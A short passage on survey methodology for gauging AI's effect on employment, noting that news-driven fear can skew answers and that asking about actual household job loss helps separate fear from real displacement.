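News coverage can also affect survey answers. After a month of headlines about AI taking jobs, people may report less satisfaction and less trust even though nothing in their own lives has changed. Their fear can affect how they vote, but it is not evidence of displacement. Asking in the same survey whether they or someone in their household has lost a job would help distinguish fear from actual displacement.

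Quiet indicators are not proof of safety either, because distress may ease as joblessness becomes normal, and political effects can take years to appear.
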